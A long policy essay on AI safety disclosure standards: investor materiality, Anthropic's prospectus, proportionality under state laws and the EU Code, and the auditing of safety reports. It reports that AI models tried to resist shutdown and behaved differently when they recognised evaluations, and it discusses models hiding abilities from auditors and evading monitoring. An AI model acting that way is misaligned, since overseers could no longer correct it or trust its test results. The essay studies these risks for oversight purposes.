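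Greater caution among investors doesn't solve this. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, who want insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence to help govern AI, value an investment as

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the spread of possible returns, and λ is the investor's dislike of uncertainty. An investor with a high λ places a lower value on risky companies. But X is the investor's own return, so E(X) and σ(X) leave out harm to outsiders unless the company has to pay for it. Tomei and colleagues concede this about E(X) and don't claim that markets alone can protect society.

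Liability is meant to make the company pay, and it works well up to a point. If an accident costs $50 billion and the courts can trace it to the developer, the owners bear nearly all of the loss and the investor test captures it. Beyond $1 trillion, the company has nothing left to pay. Compulsory insurance could raise that limit, because insurers would charge for the extra risk and the premiums would show up in cash flows. However, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, which pass such losses on to capital markets, but they think a working market in AI risk still needs legal and scientific advances.

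The penalty from lost reputation is also limited, since a company can't lose more customers than it has. But a developer whose model misbehaves in a small way may lose business long before anything terrible happens. This gives the developer a reason to be careful, but also a reason to keep small failures quiet, so reputational pressure supports disclosure rules and also depends on them to bring those failures to light.

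Diversified investors have a better reply. A pension fund that owns a slice of every listed company would lose money across its holdings in a $10 trillion accident. If the fund owns 5% of each company, and listed companies other than the developer would bear $4 trillion of the damage, its expected loss is up to $50 million a year from its stake in the developer and $200 million a year from its other holdings. The fund therefore has a selfish reason to want precautions that the developer's other owners would reject.

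The ISSB's test would not serve this fund, because it covers the prospects of the reporting company, not those of its shareholders' other investments. Four-fifths of the fund's exposure would lie outside the report. The people with the votes may also be the least diversified. According to NPR, each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion. And deaths and other suffering affect a fund only as far as they reduce profits somewhere.

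So the investor test is adequate for accidents that a developer could survive and pay for. A standard also needs the wider test to cover the severe accidents that are the main reason for AI safety reporting.

### What the largest companies mention

Saeri and colleagues compared the AI risks that companies acknowledge publicly with those that experts worry about. They studied the world's 100 largest companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They gathered 539 documents, including every company's annual report, and used a language model to look for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. People reviewed each classification. To count as acknowledging a risk, a company only had to recognise that it exists or is relevant. They took the experts' views from a survey in which 272 experts rated the same risks.

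Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that the figure for the largest 1,000 is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. Among the top 100, the most commonly acknowledged risks were discrimination (41%), weapons and cyberattacks (35%) and fraud (29%). Four companies mentioned dangerous capabilities, two mentioned misalignment (AI systems acting against human goals), and none mentioned competitive racing at the expense of safety. There was no clear relation between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how often companies acknowledged it (rank correlation −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.28).

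The results for general-purpose AI developers are the most relevant to disclosure standards, although only 13 of them were in the top 100. Eleven (85%) acknowledged discrimination and two (15%) acknowledged misalignment. The data are not enough to establish whether the investor test explains this difference. Discrimination leads to lawsuits against the company, while much of the harm from a misaligned system could fall on others, but the documents included ethics principles and other texts that companies did not write only for investors. Weapons and cyberattacks, which the experts rated among the most severe risks, were the second most acknowledged, perhaps because companies fear becoming victims of cyberattacks themselves.

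The evidence is also limited because a company can manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention it and do nothing. The sample covers only listed companies, so it left out several leading developers that were private at the time. Still, 11 of 13 companies that build general-purpose models did not mention misalignment when left to decide for themselves what matters, and it is hard to believe that it was irrelevant to them.

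Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies report on a standard set of AI risks, plus others relevant to their sector and role, and say which measures address which risk. Of the top 100 companies, 71 described some measure against AI risk, but rarely in enough detail for the researchers to match it to a particular risk.

### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic's prospectus, public since 26 October 2026, is almost the opposite case. It contains more than 90 pages of risk factors, against 37 for SpaceX by one count that NDTV Profit cites. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that in tests its own models had tried to resist shutdown and had behaved differently when they seemed to recognise an evaluation. According to Nolan, it also warned that misaligned models could undermine its safety research, because its models increasingly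 carry out that research, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

An investor document can therefore contain a good deal about severe risk, partly because shareholders who lose money can sue over what a prospectus left out. But the threat of lawsuits encourages long disclosures more than precise ones, and readers can't tell from a warning that something may happen how likely it is or what tests support the warning. The warnings also have to connect the risk to the company. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes the consequence of failing to manage safety risks as harm to Anthropic's brand, business and financial results. After a close reading, thezvi concluded that Anthropic was playing the danger down, with only brief mentions of existential risk and a rather ordinary treatment of alignment.

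Despite the warnings, investors had ordered roughly six times as many shares as Anthropic was selling by the fourth day of the roadshow. They may have read the risk factors and judged the price fair, or taken them for legal routine. The difference matters little to a regulator, because an investor can sensibly buy shares in a company whose risks fall mostly on other people.

The clearest example of different readers getting different answers came nine days before trading began. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In an earlier amendment to its prospectus, the company had said it might "imminently meet" this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had determined the threshold was met, judging by its overall progress and the models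 it expected to build. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, was dated 9 November and gave Anthropic's view, held with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold.

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But a researcher who read only the system card would have missed the more important news, which appeared in a document for prospective investors. A good disclosure standard would require a developer to publish such a finding in one place, for everyone, and to explain in each document how the company-wide judgement relates to the model in question.

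### Can one report serve everyone?

IOSCO could ask asset managers what they wanted from sustainability reports. A body judging an AI safety standard would have to ask at least four groups what they want from safety disclosures. The table is only a first guess at their answers.

| User | What they decide | What they need to know | Where a report for investors falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Whether to buy, hold or sell, and how to vote | What safety failures and delays could cost; who controls safety decisions; how much insurance covers | It leaves out damage to their other holdings |
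| Regulators | Whether to investigate, demand changes or block a model | Full test results, security details, models in internal use, and incidents within days | It often comes too late and has too little detail |
| Business customers | Whether to use a model, for which tasks and with what safeguards | How often it fails at their kind of task, whether access will last, and who pays for errors | It describes the company more than the product |
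| The public | Whether to use or accept the technology, and which rules to support | What could go badly wrong, what already has, and whether the developer kept its promises | It treats harm to them as a cost to the company |

Business customers are easy to overlook because they can negotiate for themselves. Yet Tomei and colleagues describe large firms as so unsure how to measure or control the risks of the AI they buy that some suppliers offer unlimited indemnities to keep selling. A hospital choosing a model would learn more from its error rates on medical records than from a prospectus.

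Regulators and the public are the hardest pair to satisfy together, because regulators need details that could help attackers or competitors. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* summarises Amodei's proposals for a law that would require developers to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and would let regulators block models with unacceptable risks. Regulators would need more than a public summary to decide which models to block.

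Separate versions also cause problems. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and thezvi complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted from METR's published report some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Outside readers got the conclusions but had to trust METR for part of the reasoning.

A developer could use a single set of facts for all readers, but it would probably need more than one document. It would write a common account of its models, severe risks, test results, incidents and safeguards, and publish as much of it as it safely could. The public version would mark each omission and give the reason. Regulators would get the full account, while investors and customers would get additional information about finances and products.

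The standard would also have to limit the wider test, because a report that tried to answer all of society's questions would bury the important ones. A short, fixed list of severe risks would address this. Every developer would have to report on each risk and give its reasons, even when it believed the risk was low. Materiality could still govern everything else, but it shouldn't let a developer leave out a risk to millions of people because its shareholders wouldn't be concerned about it.

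## Proportionality: how much to ask, and of whom

A fixed list of severe risks settles what developers must report on, but not whether a company with thirty staff must write as long a report as Google. Proportionality is the fit between what a standard requires and the risk, size and capacity of the company reporting. A standard can get this wrong by requiring unnecessary paperwork from a harmless company or by accepting a single page from a dangerous one.

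Risk, size and capacity often go together, since the largest developers tend to have the most capable models and the most people to test them, but they matter for different reasons. A model's risk determines how much other people need to know about it, the company's size determines how easily it can bear a given cost, and its capacity, meaning staff, tools and data, determines whether it can produce the information at all. A start-up that has raised $3 billion and sells nothing is small by revenue, yet it could hire any evaluator it likes. A car maker that has just bought an AI laboratory has enormous revenue but may have nobody who knows how to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. A standard should therefore not use one of these measures as a substitute for another.

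### What the ISSB lets companies leave out

The ISSB's reliefs are mostly about capacity. The IFRS Foundation lists them as part of a wider plan that also includes consistent phasing-in across countries and training for companies and regulators.

One provision limits how hard a company must look for information. For some disclosures, it need only use well-founded information available by the reporting date "without undue cost or effort". Under this wording, a small manufacturer wouldn't have to commission a study of flood risk at every supplier, but it couldn't ignore data already in its files.

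Another device lets a company leave out figures for the financial effects of a sustainability risk if it lacks the "skills, capabilities and resources" to provide them, or if it can't separate those effects from others. According to IOSCO, the company must still explain why it has no figures, describe the effects in words, and give a combined figure for several effects where that would be useful.

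The ISSB also phased in some requirements. In its first year of applying the standards, a company may omit comparisons with the previous period and keep a different method of measuring emissions that it used the year before. Jurisdictions can extend these reliefs.

IOSCO judged the possible loss of comparability acceptable, but asked the ISSB for more guidance on both phrases. Accountants already know "undue cost or effort" from financial reporting, though it is harder to apply to sustainability, while "skills, capabilities and resources" is newer and has little guidance. IOSCO was right to ask, because each company is the first to judge what it is unable to do, and a vague test gives it a lot of discretion.

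The duty to explain a gap and offer a substitute would work well for AI, but the "undue cost" test would not. A flood plain exists whether or not a company looks at a map, while evidence that a model can help make a weapon usually doesn't exist until somebody runs the test. A developer excused from reporting information it doesn't have could avoid running the test at all. An AI standard could let a company with few resources run a cheaper test, but it should not let the company skip testing for a severe risk.

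### Two numbers in three states

California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds to decide which developers to cover. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion steps of arithmetic), including any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The same thresholds appear in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and in the engrossed form (the text before final passage) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

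| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
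| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |

New York and Illinois also reserve their main civil penalties for large developers. A smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law, but neither state's act sets a fine for doing so.

California uses computing power as a proxy for a model's risk and revenue as a proxy for a company's size. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the state wanted to reach the largest developers and the models most likely to cause catastrophe without burdening smaller companies and less capable systems. Both numbers are simple, and a company can estimate them before it starts training. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether companies can tell early and easily if the law covers them and whether outsiders can check. Those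 criteria favour computing power and revenue over capability, which nobody can measure until the model exists.

But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as frontier models advance. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 would probably be well behind the leaders. Better training methods also let developers get more capability from less computing power, so some dangerous models could stay below the threshold. California's own expert report had already argued that fixed thresholds may miss risky small models and over-regulate harmless large ones, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*.

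SB 53 acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed. The Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, so changing them could take a year or more.

The EU Code (Samwald and colleagues) instead makes the level of detail in a developer's documentation and reporting proportionate to the systemic risk at each stage of a model's life. Separately, small and medium-sized enterprises and somewhat larger "small mid-caps" may cut the detail in a Model Report "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints", and may give oversight of risk to one board member rather than a committee. The Code also says that these firms may be exempted from some reporting commitments, but does not specify which ones.

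For the most part, size affects how much a small European signatory writes, while in the three American states it determines whether the public sees any risk assessment. The European approach is fairer to the reader but harder to predict, because the developer is the first to judge what is "proportionate".

### How much a report costs

Smaller companies have a good argument for relief, because much of the cost of reporting is fixed. A company has to build the tests, write the documents and pay the lawyers however much it sells, so these costs take up a larger share of a small company's revenue.

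- For a company with $10 billion in revenue, it is 0.02%.
- At the $500 million threshold, it is 0.4%.
- For a company with $20 million in revenue, it is 10%.

A 10% tax on revenue could bankrupt a young company or keep one from starting, which would leave frontier AI to the few firms that already dominate it. Safety rules that protect incumbents hurt users as well as the companies they shut out, because users would have fewer developers to choose from.

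Yet revenue is a poor measure of what an AI developer can afford, because investors pay for most training runs long before customers do. The New York State Senate's original RAISE Act counted a model as frontier only if the computing power to train it cost more than $100 million. A $2 million report would add 2% to the cost of a $100 million training run, whatever the company's sales, so any developer that can pay for the training can also pay for the report.

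The argument is much stronger for models that are cheap to train. The same act also covered models made by distillation (training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one) if the computing power cost more than $5 million. At that threshold, the report would add 40% to the cost. So the case for relief is weakest for companies just under California's revenue threshold and strongest for companies that the compute threshold already leaves out.

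A standard setter can also lower the cost. The EU Code encourages developers to share test methods and infrastructure, and smaller signatories can ask the AI Office for help monitoring their models after release. If ten small companies split the cost of a $2 million test suite equally, each would pay $200,000 and readers would still get the results. It makes sense to try lowering costs before excusing anyone from reporting.

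### Four hard cases

Suppose a company with 40 staff and $20 million in revenue trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, and the model turns out to give expert help with growing dangerous viruses. In all three states the company must publish which languages the model supports, but not whether anyone tested it for biological risk. It can't lie about the danger, though it seems free to say nothing until there is an incident. Under the EU Code it would have to give the AI Office a Model Report, perhaps a short one, justifying its decision to accept the risk. The European result is clearly better, provided that "less detail" never means leaving out the test results. If the company had trained a specialist biology model rather than a general one, the American laws would not apply to it.

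Suppose another company uses distillation to match last year's best model for $8 million. Its training uses far fewer than 10^26 operations. New York's original clause would have covered the new model if the stronger model it was distilled from counted as a frontier model, but the 2026 amendment has no such clause. Arguably this hardly matters, because people can already get last year's capabilities. The EU Code partly reflects this reasoning, since it lets a developer skip the public summary for a model that is at least as safe as an accepted reference model.

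Two models with the same capabilities can carry very different risks. The developer of last year's model may have monitored its users, blocked suspicious accounts and filtered dangerous answers, while the developer of the cheap copy may do none of this. A better rule would be based on capability, requiring a developer to report if its model matched, on a short set of dangerous-capability tests, any model that already required a report. This would also catch a company that reached the same level through better training methods, which the distillation clause would have missed. However, companies below the compute threshold would have to run the tests to find out whether they were covered, so the tests would have to be cheap.

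Releasing a model's weights openly also affects how much a standard should ask. The American laws treat it as an ordinary deployment and require the same transparency report as for a chatbot. The EU Code ends the duty to protect the weights once they are public, which is sensible because anyone can then download them. But it also exempts every model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. One careless release could therefore lower the security duties of every company whose models are less capable than the one released.

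Reporting duties should be heavier for an open release because the developer can't take it back. Outsiders can remove the safeguards, often with little computing power. Under SB 53, someone who did so would probably not count as a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power they used. The original developer's report may be the only one anyone publishes, so it should describe how the model behaves without its safeguards. The EU Code already has a similar requirement. Developers must compare the risks with and without mitigations in the Model Report, but the Code doesn't guarantee that the public will see the comparison.

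A large company with a low-risk model is the least worrying case. Suppose a firm with $10 billion in revenue trains a huge model for translation and customer service that is less capable than rival models at anything dangerous. The firm must make the full set of American disclosures. That is more than readers need, but it costs the firm almost nothing, and outsiders cannot know that the model is low-risk until the firm shows them. The main problem is for readers, who could face 200 such reports by 2030 and miss the few that matter. A short form would solve this. The firm would give its screening result for each severe risk and would report more only if a result was worrying.

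### When the developer blacks out the page

Deciding what to redact from a finished report is also a question of proportion. The standard's redaction rules have to balance the harm of publishing each detail, such as a prompt that got a model to explain nerve agents, against what readers lose without it.

SB 53 lets a developer redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York and Illinois copied this rule almost word for word.

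Trade secrets are the weak point of the redaction clause. Almost anything about a model, including a bad test result, might be worth something to a competitor, whereas a developer can usually protect public safety by removing a recipe or an attack method and leaving the conclusion in place. The clause also doesn't require developers to send the unredacted version to anyone, so the developer initially decides which redactions are "necessary". New York's regulator could narrow the gap through its rulemaking power, which expressly covers having developers send it their frameworks. In Illinois an auditor sees the unredacted text, but the state agency and the attorney general get a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The EU's AI Office receives everything except what national security law protects, although the public version may omit sensitive commercial information.

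A standard needs a few firm rules on redaction so that public reports stay informative. Every public version should state which severe risks the developer tested for, whether the model reached a danger threshold, what the developer then did, and whether outsiders took part. In a report on a biological test, the developer could redact the questions, the organism and the successful prompts. It would still have to state that, say, 30 novices took part, that the model helped them enough to cross the developer's threshold, and that the developer delayed release.

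Where a developer removes a number, it should give a range or a combined figure, much as the ISSB requires of companies that can't separate financial effects. An independent reviewer should also read the full version and state publicly whether the redacted one gives a fair picture. Redactions should expire, because the reason for them may not last. For instance, a vulnerability the developer has since fixed may no longer need protecting.

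One serious objection is that disclosing even the bare fact that a model crossed a threshold could help criminals choose which model to steal or misuse. In rare cases that risk could justify delaying disclosure, but a public authority should make that decision, because the developer has a commercial interest in keeping bad news quiet.

### A test for the endorsing body

An endorsing body could test a standard's proportionality in five steps, using only the text and a few invented companies.

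1. Run the four hard cases through the standard and write down what each company would have to publish. The standard fails if a developer whose model could cause severe harm need not say whether it tested for that harm.
2. List every relief for small or inexperienced companies. A relief may shorten a report, simplify a test or allow more time, but it should not remove a severe risk or a test result.
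3. Check that a company using a relief must say so, explain why and provide the best substitute it has. The relief should end on a date, or when the company or its model outgrows it.
4. Find out who can change the thresholds and how long it would take. If new models arrive faster than the standard setter can act, the standard needs a capability trigger as well.
5. Write a complete sample report and redact everything that the text permits. Then give it to an investor, a business customer and a member of the public, and ask them what the developer found and what it did about it. If they can't tell, the redaction rules are too loose.

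SB 53 would fail the first step because of the small company with the dangerous virus model, and its trade-secret clause would make the fifth step hard to pass. The EU Code would do better on the first step, at least for what the AI Office receives, but could fail the fifth because developers publish summaries only where necessary. The endorsing body wouldn't have to reject either outright. If the redaction rules were tightened, for example, it could endorse SB 53 for large developers and state plainly that the endorsement covers no one else.

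## Assurability: whether the reports can be checked

A safety report can cover every severe risk in clear language and still be wrong, and most readers have no way to find out. They can rely on assurance, which is an independent practitioner's stated conclusion on whether the reported information is reliable. A disclosure standard is assurable if it requires developers to report things a practitioner could check and to keep the evidence. An endorsing body can largely judge this from the text of the standard, even if no developer has yet hired an auditor.

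### What an assurance practitioner needs

A practitioner needs a defined subject, suitable criteria, enough evidence and a stated level of confidence.

If a developer asked an auditor to confirm that "our AI is safe", the auditor couldn't start, because the developer runs many models, and each behaves differently depending on which filters are on. The auditor could examine a specific system, such as "the version released on 3 March, with its normal safeguards".

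Auditors check a report against the standard's criteria, so the criteria need to be specific. If a standard requires "appropriate" testing, two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same test qualifies. They would probably agree if the standard required a test for each risk on a fixed list, run on the final version of the model. Readers also need to be able to see the criteria. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House reviewed a framework for vetting frontier models before release with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but had no plans to publish it. If a developer announced that its model had passed, outsiders would not know which requirements the model had met.

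Auditors can check a report only if the evidence behind it still exists and is available to them. A developer that deletes its test logs after a month may have reported the test truthfully, but nobody can confirm the report once the logs are gone.

Practitioners usually offer one of two levels of confidence. For limited assurance, they do a restricted amount of work and state that they found nothing to suggest the report is wrong. For reasonable assurance, they do enough work to state that the report is accurate in all important respects. Neither is a guarantee, and a reader who mistakes limited assurance for reasonable assurance will trust the report too much. A standard should therefore require developers to publish the level of assurance along with the conclusion.

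### How IOSCO tested for assurability

To judge whether the ISSB's standards made assurance easier, IOSCO started from the qualities that IFRS S1 expects of information. The fundamental qualities are relevance, which includes materiality, and faithful representation, which means the information is complete, neutral and accurate. Comparability, verifiability, timeliness and understandability make the information more useful. Verifiability matters most to an auditor. It means that knowledgeable, independent people could examine the information and broadly agree that it is a fair account.

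Auditors of financial statements test "assertions", which are claims a company makes implicitly by publishing a figure. IOSCO found three of them most relevant to sustainability reports: existence, occurrence and completeness. In an AI safety report, existence would mean that a safeguard is real, occurrence that a test took place, and completeness that the developer has left out nothing important.

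To check occurrence, auditors start with the report and look for the evidence behind it. To check completeness, they start with the underlying records and check whether the report includes everything important. This takes much more access, because auditors need to see records that the developer never mentioned.

The standards passed, but IOSCO expected auditors to have trouble with forward-looking information and with new kinds of judgement, such as a company's decision that it lacks the skills to produce a figure. It left both problems to further guidance and to the forthcoming standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board.

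Forecasts are central to AI safety. An auditor can't confirm a claim like "We don't expect this model to cause catastrophic harm", but can check the data behind it, ask whether the assumptions are reasonable, and find out whether managers use the same forecast in their planning. The EU Code helps the auditor by requiring developers to say what would make their justification fail, but a risk summary under SB 53 may not contain any assumptions to check.

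IOSCO reached its conclusion by reading the standards. That was reasonable in a field with a large auditing profession, but AI auditors have much less experience. A body considering an AI standard could also have two auditors separately check the same sample report. If they reach different conclusions because the standard's wording allows it, the standard isn't ready to endorse.

### Four statements from a safety report

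The four statements below are typical of the claims a developer might make about a new model, ordered from easiest to hardest to check.

| Statement | What an auditor can check | Evidence and access needed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We tested the model for biological risk before release" | Whether the test took place, when, and on which version | Dated logs, version records, interviews with the testers | Whether the test was any good |
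| "It scored 22%" | Whether the records support the score, and whether a repeat gives a similar one | Questions, raw answers and scoring rules; access to the same version with the same settings | Whether the score predicts real danger |
| "Our safeguards are sufficient" | Whether the evidence supports the developer's argument, and whether it met its own criteria | The full risk assessment; the ability to attack the model with and without its safeguards | Whether a better attacker would succeed |
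| "No serious incident occurred" | Whether the developer searched properly and reported what it found | Logs for every model, including internal ones; incident records; outside complaints; staff interviews | Incidents that nobody logged or that somebody hid |

The main difficulty in checking the claim about testing is confirming which version of the model was tested. Developers produce many versions of a model during training, and a test on an early one may reveal little about the model that people use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest that auditors compare statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined matches the one the company deployed.

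Readers need to know how a test was run to interpret its score. Suppose a model solves a task 10% of the time. If the testers allow it ten independent attempts, it will succeed at least once about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A developer could honestly report either number, so the standard must require the developer to state how many attempts the model was allowed.

Chance also limits what a repeat test can show. Suppose the developer's 22% comes from 200 questions, and the auditor tests the same model on 200 new questions of the same kind. Even if nobody has made a mistake, the two scores could easily differ by as much as 8 percentage points, so a score of 29% from the auditor wouldn't show that the developer made an error. But if the developer treats 25% as its danger threshold, neither score is precise enough to show which side of the threshold the model is on, and the report should make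 this clear.

Researchers have begun to write standards for reporting test results. STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), released in 2025, lists what a developer should disclose so that outsiders can interpret the results. It started with chemical and biological tests. Brundage and colleagues also mention AEF-1, an initial statement from a forum of third-party evaluators. A disclosure standard could refer to documents like these rather than write its own rules for each test, but the endorsing body would then have to examine them too. IOSCO set a precedent to avoid when it decided not to endorse the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, on which IFRS S2 relies.

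"Sufficient" has no meaning until the developer says what the safeguards must withstand. An auditor could check a more specific claim, such as "ten experienced testers with 40 hours each failed to get usable instructions for any agent on our list". Even then, the auditor can reject the claim of sufficiency with more confidence than it can confirm it. As Brundage and colleagues point out about security testing, a successful attack proves that a defence is weak, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it's strong.

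The EU Code requires random samples, which make it fairly easy for the AI Office to check claims about tests and scores. Under SB 53, developers must keep unredacted documents. This preserves their claims, but not necessarily the logs an auditor would need to verify them.

### Checking a company against its own promises

An outside reviewer can also check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) call this a compliance review. They distinguish it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

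A company with an undemanding framework can easily pass a compliance review. SaferAI gave most frameworks low scores in 2025, so a clean result would often be poor evidence of safety. Knowing that a company does what it has promised would still be useful, particularly in California, where it is illegal for a company to break its own framework.

Vague promises are the main obstacle to checking the reports. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's policy, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before it makes its final decisions. No reviewer could find Anthropic in breach of that clause, whether or not it consulted anyone. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such clauses with conditional commitments that specify what triggers a consultation.

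They also describe how to turn a broad aim into something a reviewer can test. For example, a company that has promised to keep its safety case (its structured argument that a model is safe) accurate after release could appoint two people to monitor it, review possible threats every quarter and hold a meeting after each release. The reviewer would then check a random selection of these controls. These checks produce clear answers, but a company could hold every meeting and still have an inaccurate safety case, so the reviewer also has to judge whether the controls keep the safety case accurate.

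Reviewers can read board minutes, organisation charts and internal procedures, carry out interviews and observation, or use technical evidence such as logs and their own tests. Deeper access gives more reliable results but costs more and increases the risk of leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest tracking which files reviewers read, limiting each reviewer's access and providing secure rooms for sensitive documents.

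Some errors would remain. Reviewers who want to keep a client may be too generous, and employees may hold back what they know because they fear retaliation or legal trouble for the company. Homewood and colleagues think that practices from other industries can reduce these problems. This is plausible for cost and confidentiality, but even a better reviewer can't check compliance with a framework that contains no definite commitments.

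Independent reviews of a company's safety framework can range from minimal to comprehensive. In a minimal review, an accounting firm reads mostly high-level documents and the company announces that a review took place. In a comprehensive review, accountants and technical experts examine everything up to the company's own systems, and the company publishes a summary. The company could describe either in a press release as "an independent review of our safety framework". A disclosure standard should therefore require a company that mentions a review to publish who did it, what they examined and what they concluded.

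### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing that outside auditors use confidential information to verify a developer's claims and assess its practices against relevant standards. They define four AI Assurance Levels and call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the audit can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
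| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, mostly by sending it queries, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
| 2: moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Key systems in more depth, samples of logs, decision records and staff | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
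| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Anything in the company, including the inner workings of its models | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that involves collusion or tampering with the monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

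They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they believed that auditors could already work at level 1 and could reach level 2 by the middle of the year. They considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, but thought both might become possible during 2027 with heavy investment. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at California's $500 million revenue threshold, so cost is a weak objection to level 2 for the companies that SB 53 covers most fully.

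Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could benefit from demand for audits, but their argument for examining whole companies is still convincing. An auditor who looks only at a company's public chatbot could miss an internal research model with fewer safeguards and more access to other computers. Even strong controls on how customers use a model don't restrict thieves who copy its weights from a poorly protected server.

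The levels also make their limits clearer than most auditing labels do, because each one comes with a list of what it can't detect. Financial auditors have long struggled with what Brundage and colleagues call an expectations gap, in which the public thinks an audit rules out fraud but auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Audits have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud. Enron and Wirecard both had auditors, and Enron paid its auditor $27 million for consulting and $25 million for the audit, which gave the auditor a strong reason to keep Enron happy.

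They conclude that an auditing scheme must either state that it does not cover some kinds of deception or require unusually deep access and severe penalties for lying. At levels 1 and 2, auditors largely assume that the company is not deceiving them. A developer could pass a level 2 audit while running a secret model, even if the auditor did everything correctly.

The lower levels are still useful. Carelessness is probably more common than fraud, and auditors can find it by comparing policies with records. An audit also makes fraud harder, because more employees have to lie and they leave false documents behind. But if a standard lets a developer write "independently audited" without giving the level, readers may assume protection they don't have.

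### Why a model is harder to audit than a set of accounts

AI auditors often have to use tests that nobody has shown to be reliable. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and sometimes have only days. Evaluators use different scoring rules and definitions of a dangerous capability. Test questions may also have leaked into the model's training data, which inflates its score. And testers with more time or skill might find worse behaviour than any found so far.

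An auditor can confirm that a developer ran a test correctly and reported the result accurately, but if the test is poor, the report will still tell readers little about the risk. Financial auditors face a milder version of this problem because they have long-established rules for measuring most of what they check. An AI standard should therefore require developers to state the known weaknesses of each test next to its result.

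Models may also behave differently when they seem to recognise a test, as Anthropic told investors its own models had done. This makes repeating the test, the auditor's most natural check, less reliable. If a model hides an ability whenever it detects an evaluation, a second team will get the same low score as the first and appear to confirm it.

Auditors can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by comparing its behaviour in tests and in ordinary use, or by examining its internal workings for signs of recognition. Both methods require access that outsiders seldom get. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators in early 2026 rarely if ever saw model internals, training data or the model's written reasoning. A developer can at least report how often its model appeared to recognise the tests. An auditor could verify that figure from a sample of transcripts,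 and readers would know how much to discount the scores.

The system may also change after the auditor leaves. A developer can give a model a new tool, loosen a filter or alter its standing instructions without training a new model, and any of these can affect how dangerous it is. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to come with a list of the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

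Under SB 53, a developer could make many small changes without "substantially" modifying its model, and the old transparency report would stay online unchanged. A standard could deal with this by requiring a short public log of changes to safeguards, tools and access. An auditor could compare the log with the company's own software records, which is one of the cheaper checks in this field.

### The Medicare portal

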